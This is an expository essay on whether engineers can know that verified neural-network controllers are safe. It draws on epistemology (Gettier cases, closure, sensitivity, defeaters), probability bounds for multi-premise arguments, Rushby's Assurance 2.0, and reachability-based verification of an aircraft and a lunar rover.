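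All sides can agree that she knows the car will stop, but they explain her knowledge differently. Warfield and Klein hold that her false belief that b is 8 can give her this knowledge. Ball and Blome-Tillmann attribute it to a tacit belief that b is at least 7, and Montminy attributes it to the records that support that claim. On Hofmann and Kohl's account, she would reason directly from the reading and the rig's known error. Luzzi, who denies that an essential falsehood can yield knowledge, can accept any of the last three explanations.

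Montminy and Klein no longer agree if we take away the records and leave her only an assurance that the rig is exactly right. Montminy would deny that she knows, because if she learned that b was not 8, she would have no reason to think it was 7 rather than 5. Klein could still say that she does. Montminy's verdict fits engineering practice better, since an engineer who found that a reading was wrong, and had no idea by how much, would repeat the test before letting anyone drive.

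This time she believes only that b is at least 7, which is true. Her only evidence is the reading from a rig that has jammed and would show 7 on any surface, including ice.

Montminy, like Ball and Blome-Tillmann, holds that she does not know the premise and so cannot know the conclusion by deducing it. Hofmann and Kohl would agree, because she does not know how far the rig can be wrong. Warfield's and Klein's examples do not settle the matter, since they involve false premises and hers is true. Luzzi argues, though, that anyone who accepts that people can gain knowledge from a false premise should also accept that they can gain it from a true premise they do not know. He reasons that if someone can know a conclusion despite the premise being false, they should also be able to know it when the premise is true but could easily have been false.

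On Luzzi's own approach, whether the engineer has knowledge depends on the track. If the car never leaves an indoor track where b is always above 7, she could hardly have been wrong, and she is in Ingrid's position. If rain often reaches the track, she could easily have been wrong. By the test in *Defeating Luzzi's dilemma*, she lacks knowledge in both cases, because learning that the rig was jammed would take away her only reason for her belief.

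Even if Luzzi is right about what she knows, a certifier should not accept her argument as it stands. Her conclusion is reliable because the track is always dry. The argument should include that fact as a premise, supported by its own evidence, and leave out the jammed rig's reading.

After good tests the week before, she believes that b is at least 7, but ice on the road has since reduced it to 3. An unnoticed fault also keeps the car from going faster than 12 m/s. The car stops in 144/6 = 24 m, a metre less than it would need at full speed with b = 8, so nothing in a log of stopping distances would look alarming. Without the fault, the car would have hit the obstacle at nearly 15 m/s.

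Like Bill with his coat, the engineer is right because two errors cancel out, and none of these positions should count her conclusion as knowledge. But here too there is a truth near her false belief, namely that the car needs no more than 30 m to stop. It follows from what she believes, and her tests support it. Warfield used a case of this kind against early versions of the nearby-truth reply. Someone sees a toy dog in a yard, takes it for a real dog, and concludes that there is an animal in the yard. The conclusion is true only because a squirrel is hidden there. "There is a dog or a squirrel in the yard" is also true, follows from the person's false belief, and is supported by the same evidence. Ball and Blome-Tillmann, and also Montminy, answer that the person must *know* the nearby truth, and neither the person looking at the yard nor the engineer does.

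Klein has more trouble explaining the icy road case, because the true claim that the car needs no more than 30 m appears to meet his conditions. He could say that learning about the ice would defeat the engineer's reasoning. But Montminy can then reply that learning about the rig's error would also defeat the reasoning of the engineer without records, who Klein says has knowledge.

### Margin as a nearby truth

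When a proof has spare margin, the engineer can know that its conclusion holds even if her value for b is inexact. Suppose she believes that b is 8, and the theorem requires only that b be at least 6.67. Her value can then be too high by up to 1.33 without affecting the conclusion. If she knows that her rig is never off by more than 1, she knows that b is at least 7, so the theorem applies.

If the rig could be off by 2, her evidence would support only the claim that b is at least 6. She would then not know that the car will stop, even though it does at b = 7.5. A margin therefore helps only someone who knows that the error is smaller than the margin. On the icy road, the rig's accuracy in last week's tests put no limit on how much the road could change afterwards.

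The theorem must also cover the nearby truth. The speaker can see at once that any audience of up to 100 will do, but engineers can't see this kind of thing by looking at a neural controller. If a verifier assumed that b is exactly 8, its result does not extend to 7.5, because a car that brakes less strongly reaches different states, and the network may respond to them differently. In the braking example, the formula shows which other values of b are safe, since stronger braking always shortens the stop. In general, engineers have to run the verifier over a range of values, such as every b from 7 to 9. Ruchkin and colleagues' cell-by-cell method shows which values near the believed one the proof covers.

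Hofmann and Kohl suggest a similar treatment for idealised models, which philosophers often call false. They think a competent user reads a model as placing a quantity within some interval, and knows from other sources how wide that interval should be. On this reading, a model that omits braking delay need not be false. It might mean only that the car stops within 5 m of the predicted point, which is close enough at b = 8, and an engineer who has measured the delay can know this.

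However, several errors may have to share one margin. At b = 7 the car needs 28.6 m to stop, which leaves 1.4 m to spare, enough for a delay of only 0.07 seconds. An engineer who checks the brakes and the delay separately, each against the full margin, may find each acceptable even though together they cause a crash.

When an environment model omits a phenomenon, there may be no similar assumption that is true and can replace the false one. For the racing car in the hallway, there was no obvious substitute for "the scanner sees every wall" that the team knew to be true and that was strong enough to prove the car safe.

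### When the premises are only probable

Engineers are often highly confident in assumptions that they would not claim to know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability*, a valid argument preserves truth but does not always preserve high probability. When an argument has only one premise, its conclusion is at least as probable as that premise, because the conclusion is true whenever the premise is. But the conclusion of an argument with several premises can be less probable than any of them.

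Adams and Levine, writing in 1975, define the uncertainty of a proposition as the probability that it is false. They state a basic theorem about it, associated above all with the philosopher Ernest Adams: the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. The proof is short. If the premises are P₁ to Pₙ and the conclusion is C, then C can be false only when at least one premise is false. So

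Pr(C is false) ≤ Pr(at least one Pᵢ is false) ≤ Pr(P₁ is false) + … + Pr(Pₙ is false).

The first step holds because the argument is valid, and the second because adding the separate probabilities counts any overlap more than once.

Suppose a safety argument depends on twenty assumptions, each with a 0.99 probability of being true. The probability that at least one is false could be as high as 0.20, so the argument guarantees only that its conclusion has a probability of at least 0.80. The worst case occurs when no two assumptions ever fail together. If they fail independently, all twenty hold with a probability of 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If they always fail together, that probability is 0.99. Real assumptions often share a cause of failure, as when rain makes a road slippery and also disturbs a sensor, but an engineer needs evidence of this before relying on a figure above 0.80.

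Twenty is a realistic number of assumptions. The racing car's proof made twelve: five fitted constants, a negligible slip angle, a constant throttle, a hallway of given dimensions, a starting range, a fixed interval between steering commands, a maximum range for the scanner and no reflections. An argument about the real car would also assume that the verifier has no relevant fault, that the car's computer calculates as the proof assumes, and that nobody has left a box in the hallway. The engineer still has to add up the uncertainties if she writes all her assumptions as one sentence, because the uncertainty of that sentence may be as high as 0.20.

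These figures are lower limits. Let E be the claim that the environment is as modelled and S the claim that the car is safe. Then

Pr(S) = Pr(S | E) Pr(E) + Pr(S | not E) Pr(not E).

If the theorem is certain, Pr(S | E) is 1. If Pr(E) is 0.80, then Pr(S) is between 0.80 and 1, depending on how often the car is safe when the model is wrong. The proof doesn't establish that rate, but test runs can estimate it. In the uncovered hallway, where the scanner model was wrong, the verified networks were still safe in 64 of 100 runs. If the car were safe at that rate whenever its model was wrong, Pr(S) would be about 0.93. *Degradation in Probability Logic*, by Wallmann and Kleiter, studies such intervals for many forms of argument and reports Angelo Gilio's result that they widen as the number of premises grows.

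Weakening an assumption makes it more probable. "Exactly 8" has a probability close to zero, so an argument that relies on it provides almost no assurance, while "at least 7" may well have a probability of 0.99.

### The lottery and the preface

The same arithmetic appears in two paradoxes about belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lottery with a million tickets and exactly one winner. A person is plausibly justified in believing, of each ticket, that it will lose. Together, these million beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. Adams and Levine note that the paradox requires the conclusion to depend on many premises. Each premise has an uncertainty of one in a million, so the uncertainties add up to 1. Because only one ticket can win, no two premises can both be false, and the conclusion is as uncertain as the theorem allows.

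The preface paradox, which the logician David Makinson described in 1965, is closer to an engineer's situation. An author has checked every statement in her book and believes each one. In the preface she writes that the book no doubt still contains mistakes, which is also reasonable, since other careful books have contained them. So she believes each statement and also believes that they are not all true. Unlike in the lottery, there may be no mistake, and one mistake need not rule out another.

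An engineer who signs off twenty assumptions with 99% confidence in each partly shares the author's problem. If the assumptions are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one is false, so she can reasonably sign off each one and still refuse to sign a statement that all twenty hold. With 69 such assumptions, she should think it more likely than not that at least one is false, which puts her fully in the author's position. The same calculation applies over time. Someone who is 99.9% sure that an assumption will hold on any given day should be only about 37% sure that it will hold on all of the next thousand days, if the days are independent.

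Closure for several premises therefore looks doubtful for justified belief. If a probability of 0.95 were enough to justify a belief, each of the twenty assumptions would qualify but their conjunction would not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that closure for knowledge would fail in the same way if people could know things without being certain of them, but that this is far more controversial. If knowledge doesn't require certainty, a certifier might know the theorem and all twenty assumptions, deduce that the car is safe, and still not know that it is. Requiring certainty would preserve closure, but then hardly anyone would know how well a road grips.

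The sum also shows where further evidence would help most, including evidence from monitors that check individual assumptions while the car is driving. Suppose nineteen premises, including the claim that the verifier worked correctly, each have a probability of 0.999, and the twentieth, that the road is dry, has a probability of 0.9. The conclusion then has a probability of at least 0.881. Checking the proof until it was beyond doubt would raise this bound to only 0.882, whereas establishing for certain that the road was dry would raise it to 0.981.

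## What would make a justified belief in safety knowledge

The engineer's belief that the car would stop on the icy road was justified, but it was true only by luck, because a fault happened to keep the car slow. Epistemologists have long agreed with Plato that this kind of luck is incompatible with knowledge, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*. They disagree about how to rule it out. Some require the belief to come from a reliable method. Others require that the person would not hold the belief if it were false, that the belief could not easily have been false, or that no further truth would overturn its justification. The belief that a verified controller is safe meets some of these standards much better than others.

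### Reliable methods

In a 1929 note, Frank Ramsey proposed that knowledge must come from a reliable process. Alvin Goldman later based a theory of justification on the same idea, counting a process as reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs.

A sound verifier is a perfectly reliable source of beliefs about the conditional guarantee. Inferring from its "safe" result that the real vehicle is safe is a separate step, and the environment model and the vehicle limit how reliable that inference is. The racing-car experiments roughly measure this reliability: someone who expected every run of a verified network to be safe would have been right 90% of the time in the covered hallway, 64% in the uncovered one, and 77% overall.

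Which of these figures gives the reliability of her method depends on whether we describe the method as trusting verified networks or as trusting them only where nothing reflects the laser. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Rushby makes a similar complaint when he says that Ramsey only moved the difficulty to the definition of a reliable process. In practice, an engineer can choose the description in advance. Trusting the network only after covering the shiny surfaces is a more reliable method, but she can follow it only if she can tell which surfaces are shiny.

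Goldman had earlier proposed a causal theory of knowledge that does not require justification. The course handout *The Gettier Literature* (2007) states the theory as follows: a person knows a fact if they believe it and the belief is causally connected with the fact in an appropriate way. A proof alone does badly by this standard because the road's grip has no effect on the verifier's output. Grip does affect the reading of a brake-test rig, and it later helps to stop the car, so the reading and the stopping are causally connected.

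### Sensitivity

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person knows something only if they would not believe it, using the same method, if it were false. Philosophers call this condition sensitivity.

As on the wet road, the verifier's output does not change with the weather. If ice forms overnight and the car will no longer stop, someone who relies on the proof alone will still believe that it will. Her belief was already insensitive when the road was dry and the belief was true.

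A measure of evidence makes the point numerically. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, recommend weighing evidence by how well it separates a claim from its negation. One of their measures comes from the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If e is the evidence and c the claim, its weight is

log [Pr(e | c) / Pr(e | not c)].

The verifier is equally likely to print "safe" whether or not the road has enough grip. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a "safe" result has zero weight as evidence that the road has enough grip.

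The proof supports the claim that the car will stop, because stopping requires the network to brake correctly as well as the road to grip. Suppose an engineer gives the network a 0.5 chance of braking correctly and the road a 0.9 chance of gripping well enough. If these are independent and the car needs both to stop, its chance of stopping is 0.45. A "safe" result from a sound verifier raises this to 0.9, and no further proof about the same network can raise it higher.

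Now suppose the car has a grip sensor that reports "good" on 99% of roads with enough grip and on 5% of the others. A "good" report raises the probability that the road has enough grip from 0.9 to about 0.994. It also makes the engineer's belief roughly sensitive, since the sensor would probably not have reported "good" on ice. Any sensitivity to the environment has to come from sources such as this sensor, inspections and weather reports.

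Sensitivity is more useful as a test of the verifier than of the theorem, because a mathematical truth could not have been false. The test is whether the verifier would have returned "safe" for an unsafe network, as the faulty versions of ESBMC sometimes did for unsafe programs.

Nozick's condition also conflicts with closure. After a morning brake test, an engineer's belief that the car will stop may be sensitive, because poor grip is the most likely reason for a failure and the test would have revealed it. Her belief that nobody has spilled diesel since the test is not sensitive, because she would still hold it if somebody had. On Nozick's account, she may therefore know that the car will stop without knowing that no spill will prevent it. Nozick accepted this result, but many philosophers count it against his account.

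### Modal safety

Modal safety is a different condition, which Ernest Sosa proposed in 1999. It requires that the person would not hold the belief unless it were true. Timothy Williamson's related version requires the person to avoid error in sufficiently similar cases. Duncan Pritchard's version requires the belief to be true in nearly all nearby possible worlds where the person forms it in the same way. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and it is nearby if little would have to be different.

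Sensitivity concerns the nearest situation in which the car fails to stop, however far-fetched, whereas modal safety disregards far-fetched situations. On a heated indoor track, a great deal would have to go wrong before ice could form, so an engineer who relies on a proof and has never checked for ice may have a modally safe belief. On a wet road at 1°C, her belief is not modally safe, even if the road happens to be free of ice.

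Verification contributes more to modal safety than to sensitivity. Training is partly random, so the developers could easily have ended up with a different network, perhaps one that brakes too late from a few starting positions. A handful of test drives might have missed the fault. A sound verifier would not have passed that network, so the engineer would not have believed it was safe. Even with the proof, the engineer could still easily be wrong about the road.

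An improbable event can still be close, however, in the sense that little would have to change for it to happen. A lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance would win if just a few balls fell differently. Likewise, a failure that occurs once in a billion flights might require only an unlucky combination of ordinary events. A regulator can set a limit on the probability of failure, but nobody has a comparable scale for how easily a failure could have happened.

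### Defeaters, real and misleading

Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson (1969) held that most knowledge is undefeated justified true belief. Bruce Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson's "Knowledge: Undefeated JTB"* (2013) follows their attempts to say what defeats a justification. Lehrer and Paxson first proposed that when p completely justifies a person in believing h, a true statement q defeats that justification if p and q together do not completely justify the belief.

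In the icy-road example, p is last week's brake tests together with the theorem, h is the claim that the car will stop, and q is the claim that ice has reduced the deceleration to 3 m/s². Since q is true and would remove the engineer's justification for h, the account correctly implies that she does not know that the car will stop.

The simple definition excludes too much, though. Someone sees Tom Grabit, a student he knows, steal a library book. He doesn't know that Tom's mother has said that Tom was elsewhere and that his twin brother was in the library. Her statement would make anyone who heard it hesitate, so by the simple definition it defeats the witness's justification. But the mother is a pathological liar, and Tom did steal the book. Lehrer and Paxson thought it absurd that a lie the witness never heard should deprive him of knowledge.

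They therefore added that q is a defeater only if the person is completely justified in believing q to be *false*. The engineer's tests justify her in believing that there is no ice, so the ice is still a defeater. The statement by Tom's mother no longer is, because the witness had no beliefs about her.

The addition created a loophole. Suppose the road is dry, but a weather service the engineer has never consulted has wrongly reported ice. She also believes, with good reason but wrongly, that the test track is 400 m long. Then "the service reported ice, and the track is not 400 m long" is true, but she is justified in believing it false because of its irrelevant second half, so it would count as a defeater. Their final definition closes the loophole by requiring that she also be justified in rejecting every consequence of q that would spoil her justification by itself. She has no grounds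 for denying that the service reported ice, so the combined statement does not defeat her justification.

If misleading evidence that a person hasn't seen doesn't count against their knowledge, a witness can still know what he saw despite lies he hasn't heard. This rule suits a certifier less well, because a certifier would not want an engineer to benefit from failing to read the weather report. Even if the report is wrong, someone should find it and explain why it is wrong before the car leaves.

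### Rushby's criterion

Rushby takes indefeasibility from this debate but sets aside much of the rest. In his version of the Grabit case, the mother's statement defeats the original justification, but she has dementia, which defeats her statement. Knowledge would then require that there be no *undefeated* defeaters, which seems to invite an infinite regress. Rushby departs from epistemology here, arguing that only an omniscient being can tell which beliefs are true, so the best people can aim for is well-justified belief. Many Gettier cases describe poorly justified beliefs that turn out to be true, and such beliefs are not an acceptable basis for certifying an aircraft.

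His criterion is that an assurance case is indefeasible when no new information would make us retract our belief in it or, "more realistically", when we cannot imagine any that would. He also requires the reasoning to be valid and the evidence to be credible.

The words "more realistically" weaken the criterion considerably, because a fact can overturn a belief even if nobody has imagined it. If nobody working on the early-warning station at Thule had thought of the moon, a case for its radar could have met the weaker version on the very evening that the rising moon set off a false missile warning. So a case that meets this version may still fall short of knowledge.

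One objection to the criterion is that reviewers may spend a long time on potential defeaters that prove unfounded. Rushby replies that when a case is indefeasible, its developers have already considered these defeaters and recorded their answers, so reviewers can dismiss them quickly. Another objection is that developers might pad a case with material against implausible defeaters. He leaves it to good engineering management to prevent this.

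The harder objection is that nobody can be sure of having thought of everything. Rushby replies by treating completeness as a claim that needs its own evidence. Developers may argue that a system is safe if they have dealt with every hazard, and then go through the hazards they found. They must also claim that they found them all, and support this by describing how they searched, how carefully, and how well the method has worked before. This commits them to a specific claim that reviewers can challenge.

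This is better than leaving the gap unmentioned, but it does not reveal the missing hazard, and it depends on past success with similar systems. Rushby acknowledges that his approach requires people to know and list all the possibilities. He thinks they can do this when designing a conventional airliner, but that machine learning and busy roads make it harder. He proposes gathering some of the evidence while the system is running, when monitors may detect a defeater that nobody noticed at design time.

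### Surviving a hundred million flights

Rushby also connects belief in an assurance case to the frequency of accidents. American rules require that catastrophic failures be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole life of an aircraft type, which may be 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights. Testing alone cannot show this because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, n failure-free hours, with no other information, give only about an even chance of another n. One aircraft would need about 115,000 years to fly 10⁹ hours.

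Developers, however, have other information. Let p_nf be the probability that the system has no faults, and p_F|f the probability that it fails on a given flight if it does have one. In a model due to Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo, the probability of surviving n independent flights is

p_srv(n) = p_nf + (1 − p_nf)(1 − p_F|f)ⁿ.

The first term does not shrink as n grows, because a system without faults never fails. If p_nf = 0.9, n = 10⁸ and a faulty system fails once in a million flights, the second term is practically zero and the probability of survival is 0.9. That probability is about 0.94 if a faulty system fails once in 10⁸ flights, and about 0.99 if it fails once in a billion.

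With a floor of 0.9, one in ten aircraft types approved this way may still be expected to have faults. Rushby therefore wants evidence from earlier operation that even a faulty type would probably survive. After r flights without failure, the chance of completing n flights in total without failure is p_srv(n)/p_srv(r). Nobody knows the failure rate p_F|f, but Strigini and Povyakalo showed how to find the worst case. A system that fails often would probably have failed already, and one that fails very rarely will probably survive the remaining flights, so the worst case is a rate between these.

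Suppose r is 1,000 test flights and n is 10,000. The worst case is a fault that causes failure about once in 3,800 flights. A system with this fault would have a 77% chance of passing the tests but only a 7% chance of completing all 10,000 flights. The formula gives an overall chance of about 0.93 of completing them. Rushby reports that survival is "well above" the floor when p_nf is above 0.9 and r exceeds n/10. That description seems generous at the boundary, where the remaining doubt falls only from 10% to 7%. If r is half of n, the doubt falls below 3%.

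A thousand test flights are far too few for a fleet that will make 10⁸, but Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) explains that regulators initially need confidence only in the first few months, when few aircraft are flying. Those flights then count as experience for the next period. If each stage multiplies the total by ten, five stages take the fleet from 10³ flights to 10⁸.

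This is a plausible account of how certification can work for airliners. One difficulty in applying it to a neural controller is that earlier runs are evidence of later safety only if the later runs are like them. Safe runs in the covered hallway were weak evidence about safety in the same hallway uncovered, and a car's safe record in one city may be similarly weak evidence about its safety in another.

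Developers also have to justify p_nf = 0.9. If any false assumption might hide a fault, twenty assumptions held with 0.99 confidence each guarantee a p_nf of only 0.80, and reaching 0.9 would require 0.995 confidence in each. Rushby would base the figure partly on the record of civil aircraft, none of which had suffered a catastrophic failure attributed to software that met the strictest level of the industry's guidelines, currently DO-178C. He says the Boeing 737 Max crashes are no exception, because the software apparently met its requirements and the requirements were at fault. Verified neural controllers don't yet have a comparable record, and mistakes of that kind would matter more for them, since a proof relies on people having described the environment correctly.

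### Recording and settling doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) developed these ideas into a method called *Assurance 2.0*. Under this method, a case can be indefeasible even if doubts remain, as long as people know about them and have made a conscious decision about each. It is not indefeasible if there may be doubts that nobody has noticed or addressed.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how developers handle doubts about an assurance argument. Someone attaches a doubt to a point in the argument, perhaps noting only that something seems wrong there. The developers investigate, then either dismiss the doubt or refine it into a defeater, a specific counterclaim with its own supporting argument.

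For the racing car, a reviewer might attach the doubt "shiny surfaces may disrupt the scanner" to the claim that the scanner detects every wall. Runs in the uncovered hallway would turn this doubt into a defeater: "reflections remove rays, and cars with verified networks then hit the wall". The runs would also sustain the defeater, meaning they show it to be true. The developers would then have to change the car or the argument, for example by adding a different sensor or restricting the car to buildings without such surfaces. If they had found the doubt mistaken, they could have refuted it, often by attaching a second defeater to it, and kept the exchange for later reviewers.

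A claim becomes "unsupported" when a defeater against it is sustained or when nobody has investigated a doubt about it. Every claim that depends on it also becomes "unsupported", up to the claim that the system is safe. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, a false premise does not show that the conclusion is false, so the top claim does not become "false".

Developers may accept some doubts as residual, such as the chance that two sensors fail in a system built to survive one failure, but they must then judge the risk. They have to remove or reduce any single doubt that poses a risk above the agreed threshold. Smaller risks can still add up. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an automatic code checker whose warnings people have to judge by hand. Ten such warnings might be acceptable, but a hundred would not.

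Bloomfield and Rushby, writing mainly about conventional systems, argue that justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works. Nobody understands a large neural network that well. A closed-loop proof partly makes up for this because it bounds what the network will do in the modelled environment, though it doesn't explain why. The proof gives no bound outside that environment, and developers still lack that understanding of the network.

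### Numbers for whole arguments

Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in the top claim from confidence in the parts. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway published a study of twelve of them in 2017. Five used Bayesian networks, which represent how probabilities depend on one another. Five used Dempster–Shafer theory or similar methods, which can leave some belief uncommitted. Two used other techniques. Rushby reports that Graydon and Holloway modified the proposers' own examples and found that all twelve methods could give implausible results.

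Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods were meant both to measure confidence and to check that the argument makes sense. They check the logic separately, before attaching numbers. In their paper, they combined confidence either by multiplying the probabilities of the parts or by adding up the doubts. Oddly, with both methods, deleting part of an argument raises confidence in the conclusion, because there is less to doubt. The logical check should catch the deletion, since the remaining premises no longer entail the conclusion. In August 2025 they added a note saying that they had developed more precise methods and no longer recommended these two for general use.

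Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the same two methods to part of an argument that an advanced AI model could not give meaningful help to cyberattackers. This part had only seven components, but 95% confidence in its conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each. They doubted anyone could reach this where the evidence involves judgements about the future. The calculation assumes that the argument needs every component, so two independent lines of evidence for one claim could lower the required confidence.

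Barrett and colleagues also used language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. They argue that this makes the estimates reproducible, but reproducible estimates can still be wrong if the models make the same error every time.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how to record doubts well. It draws on a survey of 46 papers to set 16 requirements for documenting a defeater, including who raised it, where it applies, what risk remains and what should prompt a review. For example, unexpected turbulence at higher altitude would defeat the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. Such a record is useful for environment models that were right when the engineers built them, because it lists the changes that should prompt a review. Gohar and colleagues have so far tried the cards in two case studies, which show that developers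 can fill them in but not that the systems become safer.

### When more is at stake

Aircraft guidelines call for more evidence where failure would do more harm. According to Rushby, DO-178C lists 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for software at Level D. Some philosophers take a similar view of knowledge, including Jason Stanley, who argued in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) that whether a person knows something can depend on how bad it would be for them to be wrong.

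Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, argues for a related view from how people make decisions. His main principle is that someone who knows a possibility is not actual may ignore it when deciding what to do. His example is two ice-cream sellers choosing where to stand on a beach. Each knows that the other will not stand at either end, since the next spot along always sells more. Each therefore ignores those options and can work out from the rest that the middle is best. Knowledge seems to be what entitles them to ignore the ends.

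The principle has a striking consequence for an operator who is 99% sure that there is no ice. Suppose the outcomes have these values:

| | Enough grip | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| **Send the car** | 5 | −1,000 |
| **Keep it in** | 0 | 0 |

Sending the car has an expected value of 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −5.05, so she should keep the car in. But if she *knew* that there was no ice, she could delete the right-hand column, and sending the car would be better. So on Weatherson's view, she does not know that there is no ice. If the obstacle were a block of foam, and hitting it meant a loss of only 10, the expected value would be 4.85. She should then send the car with or without the column, and with the same evidence she might well know that there is no ice.

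Critics find it odd that someone could lose knowledge without any change in the evidence. It would mean that a bystander with nothing to lose could know that the road was clear while the operator, who had read the same report, did not. Jessica Brown explains such cases differently. In her example, a surgeon who examined a patient in the morning knows which kidney to remove, but she should still check the notes before operating. On Brown's view, the operator may know that there is no ice, but when a mistake would be terrible, knowing is not enough to justify acting. Weatherson also discusses an objection that his view has implausible consequences for how logical reasoning extends knowledge.

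A certifier would act the same way under either view, because under both the operator needs better evidence before she sends the car. The views differ on whether "we know it is safe" could ever end the discussion. On Brown's view it could not, because someone would still have to ask what happens if the claim is wrong.

### Confidence as the aim

Perhaps the certifier should aim for a well-founded probability rather than knowledge. The operator's calculation used 99% and did not refer to knowledge. What matters on this view is that her confidence be calibrated, meaning that about 99% of the claims to which she gives 99% turn out to be true. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to a weather forecaster's record. A forecaster whose predictions of sunshine have been wrong one time in twenty can have 95% confidence in her next one.

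Calibration alone is not enough. If the road is icy on one morning in ten, someone who puts the chance of safety at 90% every morning is perfectly calibrated but never learns which mornings are dangerous. With the grip sensor described earlier, the figure would be 99.4% after a "good" report and about 9% after any other. These figures are also calibrated, and far more useful. But even 99.4% is just below the 99.5% the operator needs to justify the risk of sending the car.

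A calibrated figure also needs a record of outcomes to check it against. Forecasters get a result every day, but catastrophic failures are meant to be so rare that there will be almost none to count. Rushby interprets a p_nf of 0.9 to mean that at most one of ten systems evaluated in the same way would ever have a critical failure, which could take decades to check.

Weatherson objects that if a decision table may never leave out a possibility, it needs a column for "none of the above", which he doubts anyone could fill in. For the car, this column would contain everything the environment model omits, from harmless reflections to a collapsed bridge. A cautious engineer could enter the worst outcome, a crash, as the value, but she would still have to guess the column's probability.

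Weatherson also considers how probabilities change. In the usual account, a person learns that something is true and adjusts everything else to fit. Richard Jeffrey devised a rule for adjusting when experience makes a claim more probable without making it certain. Weatherson replies that he has never learned the precise probability of anything without also learning some other fact for sure. In the grip sensor example, the engineer arrived at 99.4% by taking for granted that the sensor had reported "good", so her confidence about the road depends on knowing what the display showed.

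## Guarantees that allow for many possible environments

The grip sensor made the engineer more confident in an assumption her argument already needed. She can also change the theorem so that it assumes less. If she can prove that the car stops on many different roads, she no longer has to know which of them it is on. She can prove safety in every environment within stated limits, or she can assign probabilities to what the environment may do and prove that an accident is unlikely.

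### Safety within stated limits

Suppose the engineer knows only that the braking car decelerates at between 7 and 9 m/s² and that its brakes respond within 0.05 seconds. If b is the deceleration and τ the delay, the car covers 20τ metres before it starts to brake and 400/2b metres afterwards. She needs to prove that

for every b in [7, 9] and every τ in [0, 0.05]: 20τ + 400/2b < 30.

The worst case, b = 7 with τ = 0.05, gives 29.6 m, so the statement is true. It combines both errors at their worst, so she cannot mistakenly check each one against the full margin.

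A neural controller needs more quantifiers, because disturbances and errors can change from moment to moment. Let X₀ be the set of starting states and F the set of failure states, such as collisions. Let d(·) be a whole history of disturbances, such as gusts of wind, and e(·) a whole history of errors in the estimated state, each staying within its limits. The theorem is then

∀x₀ ∈ X₀ ∀d(·) ∀e(·) ∀t ∈ [0, T]: x(t) ∉ F.

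The network does not appear in the list because the engineers fix it beforehand. "A single network stops the car on every road" is a much stronger claim than "for every road, some network stops the car". A network that starts braking at 40 m suits the wet road, and one that starts at 30 m suits the dry road. But the car can carry only one network, which may not be able to tell the two roads apart.

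Errors in the estimated state make the task harder. Suppose the network commands full braking when the *measured* distance is 30 m or less, and the measurement may be 2 m too long. The car may then start braking at a true distance of 28 m, so it needs a deceleration of at least 400/56, or about 7.14 m/s², rather than 6.67 m/s².

### An aircraft that misjudges its position

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, proved theorems of this kind for an aircraft and a rover. Their method gives every state a score. Let l(x) be a function that is positive outside F and zero or negative inside it. For an aircraft on a runway, l could be the distance to the nearer edge. The score V(x, t) is the lowest value of l that the worst permitted disturbances and errors can bring about between time t and the end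 of the run, T:

V(x, t) = min over d(·) and e(·) of min over s in [t, T] of l(x(s)).

If V is positive, no disturbance or error within the limits can make the system fail. The computation starts at the end of the run, where V equals l, and works backwards. At each step it uses the disturbance and error that lower the score fastest. In continuous time, this rule becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi differential equation, which a computer solves on a grid of states.

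The standard version of the method lets the controller choose the best command and assumes that it knows the true state. That assumption fails when the controller has only an estimate. Lin and colleagues instead model the estimate as the true state plus an error within fixed limits. They fix the controller and combine it with the sensor and the estimator into one system whose only inputs are the disturbance and this error. They argue that this loses no generality because the limits can always be wide enough to contain every error that occurs in use. That is correct, but setting such limits requires knowing how large those errors can be.

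In the first case, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s, starting on the centreline of a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A simple formula turns these two estimates into a steering command. The aircraft fails if it strays 10 m from the centreline within 20 seconds.

Lin and colleagues set the limits by running the network on test images from a flight simulator and recording its errors. They chose limits wide enough to contain a given share of the errors, called the coverage. The aircraft was provably safe up to a coverage of 0.9968, but at 0.997 some permitted sequence of errors took it off the runway. Each computation took two seconds or less, so they could try other settings of the steering formula, and they found some that were safe at 0.997. In the failures they examined, controllers that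 reacted too strongly to the estimated position overcorrected when the estimate was wrong, and those that reacted too strongly to the estimated heading let the aircraft drift off course while it seemed aligned.

The coverage of 0.9968 is the share of individual estimates whose errors fall within the limits, not the chance that the aircraft stays on the runway. If the network made one estimate a second, and each had an independent 0.32% chance of an error outside the limits, about 6% of 20-second runs would contain such an error. At ten estimates a second, about 47% would. One such error might not push the aircraft off the runway, but the theorem does not cover a run that contains one. The limits also describe errors on simulated images, and a real camera in rain may produce larger errors.

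The second case is a rover inspired by a NASA concept for driving long distances on the Moon at night. It estimates its position from camera images, and in the dark its possible error grows by 0.1 m a second in each direction and 0.02 radians a second in heading. Switching on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. A neural network trained to imitate a slower planning program steers the rover. Lin and colleagues bounded the network's commands with a tool from the CROWN family and used these bounds in the backward computation.

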